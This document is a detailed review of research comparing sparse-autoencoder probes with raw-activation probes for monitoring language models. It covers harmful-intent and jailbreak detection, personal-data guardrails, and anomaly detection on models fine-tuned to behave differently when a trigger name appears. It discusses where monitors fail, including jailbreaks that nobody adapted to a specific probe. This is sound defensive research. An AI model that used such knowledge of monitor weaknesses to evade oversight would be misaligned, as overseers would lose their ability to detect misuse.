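**w** · **â** = Σⱼ (**w** · **d**ⱼ) *z*ⱼ + constant

where **d**ⱼ is the direction that the decoder assigns to latent *j*. Every active latent contributes to the score, with no limit on how many. If this probe does worse than a probe on the raw activation, the restriction to a few latents can't be the cause.

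The table gives the AUROC of the probe on raw activations, then how much lower the probes on reconstructions came out.

| | Training | Same distribution, new prompts | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw activations, AUROC** | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
| **Gemma Scope reconstruction, loss** | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| **Fine-tuned SAE reconstruction, loss** | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss in AUROC is negligible on familiar prompts. On the shifted test, it is over 25 times larger for Gemma Scope, lowering the AUROC to about 0.95. About one in twenty pairs of harmful and harmless prompts is then ranked in the wrong order, compared with one in a thousand for the raw activations.

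An engineer who checked the reconstruction only on familiar data would conclude that the SAE had kept everything relevant. Apparently it kept enough information to separate HarmBench from Alpaca but lost some that was needed on other data. The SAE may also reconstruct unfamiliar prompts less accurately. The figures fit both explanations, and in both the problem comes from the SAE.

Fine-tuning recovered only 0.009 of the 0.048, about a fifth, but closed about half the gap for the sparse probes. So it may have helped mostly by concentrating the surviving information in fewer latents, and only a little by preserving more of it. Given the noise, this is only a plausible interpretation.

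### Four explanations for the failure

Afterwards the team listed four things that might have gone wrong. Overfitting to random noise isn't one of them, because the sparse probes did almost perfectly on validation prompts held out from training. The failure must come from patterns that hold throughout the training distribution but break down outside it.

Harmful intent may not be a function of a few concepts. If so, even a perfect SAE would not help, because no short list of latents could reproduce the labels. One version of this explanation is that the labels depend partly on the values of whoever wrote the labelling rules. Smith and colleagues point out that it would then be surprising that the dense probe generalised so well to other datasets. The explanation also fits poorly with the fine-tuning results, since the best single latent after fine-tuning sometimes came close to the dense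 probe. However, the dense probe's success shows only that harmful intent is easy to find in the activations, not that it is simple, because the probe's one direction can be a weighted mixture of many concepts.

A reader who commented on the post by Smith and colleagues suggested that the model might have its own concept that almost matches the benchmark's "harmful intent". An SAE that found the model's concept would be working as intended but would still score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. The reader proposed testing SAEs on something the model does, such as whether it refuses. That is a good suggestion, and the DeepMind experiment can't replace such a test because the team deliberately made its labels independent of refusal.

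Another possibility is that the right concepts exist but the SAE's latents represent them badly. A well-known example is feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers. A latent for violence might not activate on requests about poison because the SAE has a separate poison latent. A sparse probe that relies on the violence latent would then miss those requests, and the problem would go unnoticed until the test included poison. Fine-tuning made the best single latent much better, which suggests that the original latents represented the concept badly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds further evidence by comparing trained SAEs with deliberately weakened versions, such as ones whose latent directions stay fixed at random values. The weakened versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained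 SAEs, and matched them on sparse probing. If random directions do that well, a good score on either measure is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the model's concepts.

The SAE's dictionary might also lack directions that matter, so a probe has to approximate them with the available latents. This explanation has the most direct support, because the probes on reconstructions showed this kind of loss. The loss was still 0.039 after fine-tuning, so a lack of chat data accounts for only a small part of it. The SAE's built-in assumptions about how concepts are arranged could account for more. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) describes an SAE with different assumptions that recovers previously hidden concepts. Reducing reconstruction error alone may not be enough, however. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the parallel study by Kantamneni and colleagues, warns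 that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

The last explanation is that some latents represent spurious cues, and a sparse probe can pick these as readily as latents that represent real signs of harm. In an early version of the experiment, only the harmless prompts contained questions, so one of the latents that best separated the two classes was one that responded to question marks. The team fixed that problem before the final comparison, but less obvious cues may have remained. As Smith and colleagues describe the design, only the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, so a latent for one style of role-play script would have predicted harm well in training but perhaps not at all on the held-back jailbreaks.

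The team guesses that several of these explanations are true at once. Better training might fix unclean or incomplete latents, but it won't help if harmful intent isn't made of a few concepts. If spurious latents are to blame, a person could go through the probe's latents and delete the suspicious ones. The team thinks it had in effect already done this by cleaning the data, which also helped the dense probe.

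### Did the experiment test SAEs at all?

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, saw the experiment as a test of an early hope that SAEs would give a crisp and complete decomposition into understandable concepts. In an exchange on X about the post, he said that such a decomposition should have done better on this task.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed. In the same exchange, which he later copied into the post's comments, he argued that even if an SAE decomposed a model's activations perfectly, with nothing missing and every latent understandable, sparse probes might still generalise no better than dense ones. He thought the team had really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. In his view, the reasons for believing this had always been fairly weak, so the negative result was little evidence about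 SAEs in particular.

A small calculation shows why he might be right. Suppose a model stores harmfulness as +1 or −1 along the direction (1, 0) and something unrelated, such as the formality of the text, along (0.6, 0.8). Formality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. Because the directions overlap, the activation along (1, 0) equals the harmfulness plus 0.6 times the formality, and this score has an AUROC of only 0.78. A dense probe trained with labels can learn the weights (0.8, −0.6), which cancel out formality and separate the classes perfectly. *stefanhex's shortform* makes the general point that logistic regression finds imperfect feature directions and yet produces better probes. A perfect SAE latent for harmfulness would have to cancel out formality in its encoder too, and would then only match the probe's AUROC of 1.0.

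The objection doesn't account for all the results. Fine-tuning the SAE closed about half the gap, but replacing one SAE with another should have made little difference if the experiment had tested only sparse classifiers. The probes on reconstructions weren't sparse, and they did worse because of what the SAE had left out. Marks accepts that poor reconstruction and messy latents count against SAEs specifically. His argument is stronger against the original prediction that sparse probes would beat dense ones than against the finding that SAEs lose relevant information.

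Nanda answered that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent, so it counts against them if linear probes work there and SAEs don't. He would have been happy with SAE probes that were slightly worse than the dense probe. He took a large gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't really a concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad. He also said that his team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved, and that he had lost confidence because of accumulated failures, including this one.

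In reply, Marks asked what exactly the failures were evidence against. He said that when an ordinary baseline beats an SAE, people should usually conclude that the task needs interpretability less than they had thought. He counts a linear probe as an ordinary baseline if people use it only as a classifier and don't try to interpret its direction. He said he would consider the experiment fair if a person who understands the latents chose which ones the classifier could use.

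Marks had worked on that idea in a task where a classifier has to predict people's professions from short biographies without relying on gender. The training data gives no way to tell profession and gender apart, but a person can recognise the latents for gender and switch them off. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also did well. Marks said this made him less confident the method would work on harder cases, although he still thinks interpretability could solve the problem and almost nothing else could. Another commenter doubted that the problem comes up much in practice, since a team willing to put serious effort into interpretability could use that effort to collect better data.

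Senthooran Rajamanoharan, one of the post's two lead authors, took a more relaxed view. He compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which are useful for a first look at unfamiliar data but often divide it in ways nobody wanted. He said a supervised method will probably do better once researchers know what they are looking for. Marks agreed with most of this, but added that the many people who had valued SAEs as a step towards a complete and accurate account of a model's computation did have a lot of rethinking to do.

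If Rajamanoharan is right, sparse autoencoders were unlikely to show an advantage in detecting harmful intent, because the team knew precisely what it wanted to detect and had thousands of labelled examples.

### Limits of the comparison

The dense probe scored 0.999 on the shifted test, so no other method could beat it by more than 0.001. The experiment showed that sparse probes fall short of a dense probe, but it could hardly have shown them doing better, however good the SAEs were. A fair test of the team's original prediction would need a shift that substantially lowers the dense probe's score.

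The dense probe's AUROC is also a limited guide to how it would perform in deployment, where a monitor must flag no more than a tiny share of harmless prompts. Jailbreaks were added only to harmful prompts, in both training and testing, so part of the probe's score could have come from recognising jailbreaks in general. All six jailbreaks were also fixed prompts that nobody had rewritten to get past this particular probe, as a determined attacker would try to do.

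The comparison covers one concept in one model, with probes at one layer. Smith and colleagues say they can't confidently extrapolate to every kind of distribution shift.

Both kinds of probe were also trained with labels. The team did not fit a density model or any other one-class detector, on raw activations or on latents. The shifted test would have been hard for such a detector. If it had been fitted on Alpaca alone, harmless requests that sound toxic and requests to capitalize alarming text would both have been new to it, but it would have needed to classify them all as normal.

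### The decision to deprioritise SAE research

The team announced that it was deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the time being. It described its probing results as disheartening but not enough to justify the change by themselves. Other projects had reported negative results at about the same time on probing, on steering a model's behaviour and on making models forget dangerous knowledge. The results were not all independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda also co-authored the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues. The few successes the team knew of mostly involved niche or contrived tasks. It reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, good applications should not be so hard to find.

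Smith and colleagues think that SAEs are unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field has probably over-invested in them. They still recommend SAEs for exploring a dataset or a puzzling behaviour, and they don't think everyone should stop working on them. They advise people who carry on to spend less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, and more time finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks. They also said they might return to the subject if someone made real progress on its central problems.

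The Google DeepMind team's advice to engineers was more positive. After the test, the team thought linear probes could already monitor frontier models for unsafe behaviour with little compute.

The team has since moved further in the same direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes a shift over the previous year from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems where researchers can measure progress. He recommends starting with the simplest methods, including probing, and adding complexity only when they fail. By that rule, the harmful-intent task would not have needed an SAE, because the dense probe had already solved it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described himself as "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

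Some of the other evidence behind the decision is now in dispute. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims in its full title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. Steering was one of the areas where the team had cited a negative result. Success at it would make SAEs more useful in general but wouldn't make them better detectors.

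## Other comparisons that use labelled examples

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader comparison than Google DeepMind's, on 113 classification tasks, some of them hard for every kind of probe. They looked for conditions in which sparse features should help, but SAE probes did not improve average performance in any of them. Other teams have reported an advantage for SAE probes. In some of those experiments the raw-activation baseline used less of the text, but one result, on personal data in messages to a Japanese company, is harder to attribute to an unequal comparison.

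### A toolbox test on 113 tasks

Each task is to answer a yes-or-no question about a piece of text. An easy one is whether the text contains the phrase "living room", and a hard one is whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. Only a few tasks, such as recognising hate speech, toxic chat messages and spam, resemble misuse detection. The main model was the base version of Gemma 2 9B, whereas Google DeepMind had monitored the chat version.

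An SAE probe is useful if it outperforms other probes on some tasks and an engineer can tell in advance which ones. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined two engineers who each try several probes on every task, keep the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and use it on the test data. The first engineer has five methods, all applied to raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The second has the same five plus SAE probes. The difference between their test scores measures what the SAE adds.

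With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the second engineer chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and their average AUROC was slightly lower than the first engineer's.

Adding a method to the toolbox can lower the score because validation data is noisy. Suppose a dense probe has a true AUROC of 0.90 and an SAE probe 0.88, and the validation set measures each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 0.02. The SAE probe then scores higher in validation about 24% of the time, and choosing it lowers the true AUROC by 0.02. The toolbox test therefore slightly penalizes a method that is close to the baselines but never better. However, the team also compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probes did worse on average in every condition.

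Two other choices affect the comparison in opposite ways. The team used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, but an SAE might represent some concepts more cleanly at another layer. A dense probe can make up for a badly chosen layer by combining many weak cues, which a probe on 16 latents can't do. The team also narrowed down the available SAEs by their average test scores, which gave the SAE probes a small advantage.

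That search also showed that an SAE's dictionary size hardly mattered for probing. The SAE probes improved as they became less sparse, either with more active latents per token or with larger values of *k*.

The team repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. SAE probes had a strong advantage on a few tasks but again showed no overall gain.

### Scarce data, wrong labels and shifted prompts

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to do worse than other methods when data was plentiful and clean. The learning-theory argument for sparse features predicts the largest benefit with few examples, so they repeated the toolbox test with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples. They also varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes didn't meaningfully raise the average score in either case. On the smallest training sets, several methods often had perfect validation scores,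 and the team broke these ties in favour of the SAE probe. They therefore selected SAE probes often when there was very little data, but this didn't improve performance.

The team simulated wrong labels by flipping up to half of the training labels. An engineer can't choose sensibly between probes when the validation labels are wrong too, so here the team directly compared logistic regression with one SAE probe on 128 latents. The SAE probe did better on many individual tasks but not on average.

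An earlier blog post about the same project, with Kantamneni and Engels as lead authors, was much more favourable to SAE probes. On more than 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the best baseline 27% of the time across all training sizes, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, they won on more than 40% of the datasets, and when more labels were flipped, on more than 60%. The post concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to an engineer's toolkit. The authors later added a note that their results had become "substantially more negative".

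Part of the change comes from counting wins, which ignores the size of each win or loss. According to the post, SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when data was scarce, so they could win on 35% of tasks and still do worse on average. To benefit from those wins, an engineer would have to know which tasks they occur on, and validation on a few dozen examples is unreliable for this. High win rates under very heavy label noise also mean little, because when half the labels are wrong, they contain no information and both probes perform at chance.

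The paper's label-noise test used an SAE with 16,000 latents, while the post used one with a million. The smaller SAE may have made the SAE probes perform worse.

Both versions of the project suggest where SAE probes are most likely to do well. In the post, they tended to do well when a single latent could nearly solve the task. Their clearest wins under label noise were on tasks that involved detecting whether a particular phrase occurs in the text.

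The sparse features also had partial success with real label errors. The team had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. On these disputed sentences, a single SAE latent agreed with the majority more often than a probe on 128 latents, which in turn agreed more often than logistic regression on raw activations. All three had been trained on or matched to the faulty labels, but the single latent had the least freedom to fit them. Over all the sentences, though, the three were about equally accurate, so the latent must have made more mistakes on sentences with correct labels.

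The team measured performance under distribution shift on eight altered test sets. Two were deliberately difficult versions of language benchmarks, three were translations, and three changed the names in the text or swapped historical figures for cartoon characters. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on these sets, which agrees with Google DeepMind's result.

Translation caused much of the drop in performance. The latent for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts and 0.64 on French ones. The earlier post attributed this to the SAEs' mostly English training data, and reported that most differences on the other shifts were within the margin of error. The problem looks more like a gap in particular dictionaries than a flaw in sparse features in general. But the dense probes didn't have this gap and performed much better on the same translations.

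Removing irrelevant latents recovered only a little of the loss. On three of the tasks, the team asked a language model to rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions seemed, then kept only the top ones. AUROC rose by 0.024 on the "living room" task and by 0.052 on another, but didn't improve on the third. The ranking was also unreliable. On the translated "living room" prompts, the latent ranked last, whose description mentions laboratory equipment, performed best.

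Newer SAE designs didn't clearly help either. The team used the smaller Gemma 2 2B to compare eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs performed slightly better on average, but the improvement was small compared with the spread in scores and not statistically significant.

Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a model's true features might be only slightly better inputs for a probe than raw activations. They suggest checking this on models trained to play board games, where researchers know more about what the true features are. Marks raised a similar objection to the Google DeepMind test.

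### How much of the text each probe uses

The results so far come from probes on the last token. In the whole-prompt test, which covered 60 of the datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines far more often, but their win rate fell by more than half once the baselines included attention-pooled probes.

The table gives AUROCs for four of these tasks. The SAE columns show the better of two SAEs.

| Task | Raw, last token | SAE, last token | SAE, whole prompt | Raw, attention-pooled |
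|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the headline about Iran? | 0.991 | 0.947 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Is the answer about everyday physics right? | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.903 |
| Is this person a journalist? | 0.961 | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.935 |
| Is the common-sense statement true? | 0.695 | 0.708 | 0.697 | 0.697 |

Pooling helps with the headlines, where a single word can be enough to determine the answer, but the attention probe gets nearly the same benefit without an SAE. Pooling hurts the SAE probes on the physics task, probably because the model has to process the whole text before it can evaluate the answer, so the result is available only near the end. The SAE probe does win on the common-sense task, by 0.011.

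*Using dictionary learning features as classifiers*, published by Anthropic's interpretability team in the Transformer Circuits Thread in October 2024, reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting misuse related to biological weapons. The team asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared by a colleague at a lab meeting. They trained classifiers on synthetic data and tested them on several held-out datasets, using activations from a middle layer. They also trained some of the SAEs on extra biology text to improve their biology latents.

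The SAE advantage appeared when the team took maxima over tokens for both the SAE latents and the raw-activation baseline. This handicapped the baseline, because maxima suit latents much better than raw coordinates. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't rerun the comparison with a better baseline because they didn't have the data. They also point out that the comparison used a single dataset, which could be one of the few that favour SAEs.

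Gallifant, Chen and colleagues report a larger advantage in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (EMNLP 2025). Their tasks included detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text, which are closer to misuse detection than most of the 113 tasks. They summed each latent's activation over all tokens, converted sums above 1 to 1 and all others to 0, and fitted a logistic regression on the whole dictionary.

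SAE features gave an F1 score of 0.85 to 0.90 on toxic text in several languages, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a probe on raw activations. F1 combines the share of true cases that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. SAE features also did better than raw activations at predicting whether the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 would answer factual questions correctly. For this task, features from a model with 2 billion parameters worked about as well as the larger model's own.

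However, the raw-activation probe in these experiments used only the last token, while the SAE features came from the entire text. Gallifant and colleagues did not test an attention-pooled probe, so their results can't separate the benefit of sparse features from the benefit of using more tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same conversion to zeros and ones in their own whole-prompt test, and it made the SAE probes worse. Gallifant and colleagues' results were also less one-sided when a classifier trained on one language was tested on another. The full set of SAE features had the best peak scores, but probes on 10 to 50 chosen latents had a higher average.

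Prompting the model can also improve a raw-activation probe. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) compares ordinary probes, SAE probes and probes trained on activations produced after the model has received a description of the monitoring task. Adding the description significantly improved accuracy over ordinary probing on moderation, question-answering and sentiment tasks. However, it requires extra computation for every input, whereas most of an SAE's computation happens during training. Where the extra computation per input is impractical, the paper favours SAE probes over ordinary ones.

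### Personal data in messages to Rakuten

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports that SAE probes clearly outperformed stronger baselines. The task was to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in users' messages before an AI agent processed them further. Goodfire had a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells interpretability technology and its partner in the project was Rakuten, a large Japanese internet company.

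To avoid training on customers' personal data, the team trained all its detectors on synthetic messages in English and Japanese, then tested them on real ones. The real messages varied more in length and format and contained a different mix of personal data. The probes classified each token separately, using activations from layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, which ran alongside Rakuten's main model. Goodfire trained its own SAE for that layer on English and Japanese web text.

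On real messages, the SAE probe found a larger share of the personal data than any of the raw-activation probes, and its performance dropped less from synthetic to real data. The team also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a smaller language model. The SAE probe matched DeBERTa when detectors had to mark each item's exact boundaries, but did worse when marking half of an item was enough.

Goodfire put more effort into its baselines than Anthropic or Gallifant and colleagues did. It tried logistic regression and two kinds of decision-tree model on both raw activations and latents, and kept the best model for each. It also extensively tuned attention probes, which transferred to real data better than the simpler raw-activation probes but not as well as the SAE probe.

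Goodfire's test didn't include a small neural network on each token's raw activation, which would be a useful baseline. Apart from the attention probes, the best classifiers in the test were tree models, which split the data on one coordinate at a time. This suits SAE latents, since one latent may correspond to one concept, but it's an awkward way to use raw coordinates. A neural network can form its own combinations of coordinates, so it would show whether the SAE's advantage comes from its features or from how well those features suit decision trees.

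The result surprised Goodfire, since most earlier comparisons had found the opposite. Goodfire cites Apollo Research's 2025 study of probes for strategic deception and Google DeepMind's experiment as evidence that SAE probes generalise less well to new data. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, includes a concept-detection test in which SAEs did worse than directions computed from the difference between class averages.

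Goodfire argues that such tests may have underestimated SAEs because they mostly used clean labels and involved little distribution shift. This is only partly fair, because Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of their training labels, and Google DeepMind designed its test around jailbreaks that were not in the probes' training data. Goodfire also makes a narrower and more plausible claim that moving from synthetic to real messages is a different and perhaps larger shift.

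Language may be an important part of the explanation. On synthetic data, the SAE probe beat the raw-activation probe in Japanese and in the mixed setting but not in English. The Gemma SAEs that failed on translated prompts were trained mostly on English, while the training data for Goodfire's main SAE also included Japanese. An SAE can be trained on large amounts of unlabelled text, so it may provide information about a language that a small labelled dataset lacks. However, the Japanese-only comparison is hard to interpret because Goodfire used a different version of Llama and a larger SAE for it.

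SAE probes also had an advantage in Goodfire's tests when the labels were noisy, even in English. But Goodfire's noise was milder than that of Kantamneni and colleagues, who swapped positive and negative labels. Goodfire mislabelled one type of personal data as another, such as part of a phone number as an address, so the labels still showed correctly which tokens were personal.

Goodfire lists two further differences. Its main SAE had 8 latents per activation coordinate, compared with about 32 in most earlier work, and it suspects that larger dictionaries split concepts into narrow latents that generalise badly from small training sets. It also classified tokens, while the other studies classified whole texts. Goodfire's result shows that SAE probes can perform better in practice, but the cause is unknown because nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

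### Massive activations as a possible cause

SAE probes may do badly because SAEs use much of their capacity to represent massive activations, which are irrelevant to the probe's task. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examines these very large values, which language models produce in a few coordinates, often at the first token. Because of them, a single direction can account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a model's middle layers.

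SAE training minimizes squared error, so an SAE has to reproduce this direction accurately before other improvements matter much. A top-*k* SAE often does this with many latents that each point partly along the direction and whose other components cancel out. In three of the models that Delisle and Tan studied, about 63 of the 64 active latents on a token with massive activations were at least partly aligned with the direction.

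The usual measure of SAE quality, the share of activation variance reproduced, can be high even when an SAE misses much of the variance outside the dominant direction. An SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B reproduced 99.96% of the total variance. Only about 0.1% of the total lay outside the dominant direction, and the SAE missed a third of that.

Delisle and Tan also compared probes on latents with probes on full raw activations. They averaged both kinds of input over the same tokens, so neither kind of probe used more of the text. The tasks were to classify film reviews, product reviews, news topics and emotions. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent for five of their eight models.

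| Model | Full raw activation | 100 latents | 20 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 75.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 83.9 | 82.6 | 78.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.2 | 82.0 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 83.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.4 | 83.9 | 79.8 |

Across all eight models, probes on 20 latents were about 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than dense probes. The gap shrank to about 1 to 4 points with 100 latents, so at least part of it comes from restricting the probe to very few latents. The SAEs were also fairly small, and Delisle and Tan trained each on only 5 million tokens, so larger SAEs might do better.

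To test their explanation, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the activations, trained new SAEs on the rest, and handled the removed part separately. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this reduced the error outside the dominant direction by about a third, but accuracy with 20 latents rose only from 78.9% to 79.3%. Across all models, the average change in accuracy was between −0.3 and +1.0 percentage points.

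Massive activations therefore can't explain most of the gap. The Gemma 2 9B result also supports this conclusion, since that model had the least dominant direction of the models tested but still had a gap of 6.6 points with 20 latents. Massive activations don't explain the earlier negative results well either, because Google DeepMind and Kantamneni et al. mainly used the published Gemma Scope SAEs, for which the error outside the dominant direction was only a few per cent higher than the overall error.

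Even after the fix, the Qwen SAE failed to reconstruct about 22% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Google DeepMind's tests on reconstructed activations suggested that such losses could still weaken a probe, but massive activations aren't the main cause of these losses.

### What developers use in practice

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini and the first stage of Anthropic's jailbreak detector both work on raw activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier with 2% of the monitored model's size, and added almost no computation. Retraining only the model's final layer worked even better and outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size.

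Rakuten chose SAE probes, in what Goodfire describes as the first known use of SAEs in a company's guardrails for language models. The SAE encoder adds little to Rakuten's costs because the detector already has to run Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire estimates that the probe costs between a tenth and a five-hundredth as much as using a large language model with similar accuracy, and notes that raw-activation probes would save just as much. The SAE probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 96% at finding personal data, compared with 51% when Goodfire simply asked the same model to find it.

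## Models trained to behave differently in one context, detected from normal data alone

Google DeepMind, Kantamneni and colleagues, and Goodfire all had labelled examples of what they wanted to detect, but developers have no such examples of unforeseen misbehaviour. To study this harder problem, researchers train a model to behave differently in one context and test whether a detector fitted only on its ordinary behaviour can flag the change. In the main experiment of this kind, SAE features and raw activations performed equally well, but nearly all the tasks were too easy or too hard to reveal a difference.

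### Familiar outputs produced by an unusual route

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), posed the problem in 2022 and called it mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a model that predicts what security cameras will record in a vault containing a diamond. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what information about the world a model holds internally.) In the training data, the diamond always appears on camera because it is really there. The model then predicts the same normal-looking picture for a case in which a robber swaps the diamond for a fake, but it produces that prediction through a different internal process. A good detector should flag this difference even without any prior information about fakes.

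Detecting unusual inputs is a different task because, as Christiano points out, a model may behave anomalously on an ordinary input and normally on a very strange one. A detector that met his definition would not flag unusual inputs on which the model behaved normally. He hoped to build one by finding an explanation of the model's normal behaviour and checking whether it still applied to each new input, but he acknowledged that he did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation". He suggested backdoors as a cleaner test case, where someone trains a model to misbehave on a trigger and the detector, fitted on clean data, has to pick out inputs with the trigger.

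Johnston and colleagues replace explanations with a much cruder assumption, that a model's activations will be statistical outliers when it produces its output in an unusual way. This assumption lets them use ordinary scores such as the Mahalanobis distance, but it also brings back the risk of flagging inputs that are merely new.

### Quirky models as a test with known answers

EleutherAI trained its "quirky" models to answer truthfully when the prompt names Alice and by a faulty rule when it names Bob. A prompt might ask whether Alice thinks a certain city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. The experimenters choose the name, so they know which behaviour they trained the model to show on each prompt, but nobody has this ground truth for real misbehaviour.

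Bob's rule often gives the right answer, and on those questions the model gives the same output for both names but computes it differently. Detectors still worked surprisingly well there. On Llama 3.1 8B, the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations had an average AUROC of 0.750 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.712 where they disagree, so it wasn't just detecting wrong answers.

In the original version of the test, a simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95. But every normal prompt contained the word "Alice" and no anomalous prompt did, so the name alone was enough to tell them apart. EleutherAI therefore created a group of 16 names for each character. The detector's trusted data used four names from Alice's group and only the easiest quarter of questions. The test used the other twelve names from each group and the hardest quarter of questions. On Mistral 7B, an older open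 model, the extra names made detection easier only for modular addition, and in many cases made it much harder. This suggests that the earlier detectors had probably relied on the name.

### The SAE test on Llama 3.1

EleutherAI then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B in the same way and tried two scores on SAE latents, the diagonal Mahalanobis distance and the count of never-seen latents. It used top-*k* SAEs trained on layers 23 and 29 of the base model. These were probably EleutherAI's own *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x*, trained on about 8.5 billion tokens of web text and published around September 2024.

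EleutherAI's blog post about the test is undated, but the test was run between July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, and April 2025, when Johnston and colleagues published a paper that includes the results. The test is therefore roughly two years old and doesn't directly measure newer SAEs. The blog post shows the results only in charts, but the paper gives figures for each task. The table lists AUROCs after combining scores across layers, and its arithmetic column averages the paper's figures for five tasks.

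| Detector | All ten tasks | Five arithmetic tasks | City populations | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, Mahalanobis | 0.741 | 0.993 | 0.491 | 0.541 |
| SAE latents, diagonal Mahalanobis | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.486 | 0.432 |
| SAE latents, never-seen count | 0.737 | 0.997 | 0.481 | 0.454 |
| Normalising flow, Mahalanobis | 0.737 | 0.993 | 0.475 | 0.553 |
| Normalising flow, density | 0.581 | 0.659 | 0.472 | 0.565 |

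The raw activations and the SAE latents have almost equal overall averages. Both are close to perfect on arithmetic, and both are close to guessing or below it on the other two tasks shown. A tie at either extreme gives little information about which features are better.

The other three tasks are science questions, natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and naming the hemisphere a city is in. Llama never properly learned to treat the two groups of names differently on these tasks, so there was no anomaly to detect. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but their averages are correct only if all three are included.

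Modular addition was the only arithmetic task that left some room for improvement. The two SAE scores had AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.986, compared with 0.964 for the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. This difference is small and comes from a single task, and the local outlier factor, also computed on raw activations, reached 1.000.

The paper's averages over individual layers could mislead a reader comparing latents with raw activations, because the two averages cover different layers. On arithmetic, the diagonal Mahalanobis distance on latents averages 0.994 and the raw Mahalanobis distance 0.913, but the raw average includes many more layers, some of them early. The normalising flow used the same two layers as the SAEs, and the Mahalanobis distance on its output averages 0.989, so the choice of layers explains nearly all of the difference.

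Johnston and colleagues also report that the AUROC of the never-seen count correlates at 0.99 with that of the raw Mahalanobis distance across tasks and layers. They conclude that most activation-based detectors make the same distinctions. That may be true, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two detectors that succeed on arithmetic and fail on everything else will have highly correlated AUROCs, even if they rank individual prompts quite differently.

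Using SAEs from the base model was also a disadvantage. Fine-tuning created the distinction between the two groups of names, so these SAEs were unlikely to have a latent for "one of the Bob-like names".

EleutherAI tried SAE features only on Llama, but a test on Mistral might also have been more informative. Averaged over Mistral's layers, the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.867 on city populations and 0.812 on hemispheres, which leaves room for another detector to do better or worse.

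The normalising flow's results differed greatly depending on the anomaly score. Its own density detected anomalies poorly, probably because of the fine-tuning or the unusual prompts. EleutherAI could not distinguish the results of Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output from those of Mahalanobis distance on raw activations from the same layers, even on individual tasks. EleutherAI found this somewhat surprising, since a flow should change the distribution of activations considerably. The flow may have acted almost linearly on these prompts, which would have left the full Mahalanobis distance nearly unchanged.

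### No detector works on every task

Johnston and colleagues tried many combinations of features and scoring rules, most without an SAE. The table gives the best AUROC on each task among detectors fitted only on trusted data. These figures are optimistic because choosing the best detector for each task requires labelled anomalies.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.976 to 1.000 | 1.000 |
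| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Natural language inference | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Hemispheres | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.642 | 0.572 |

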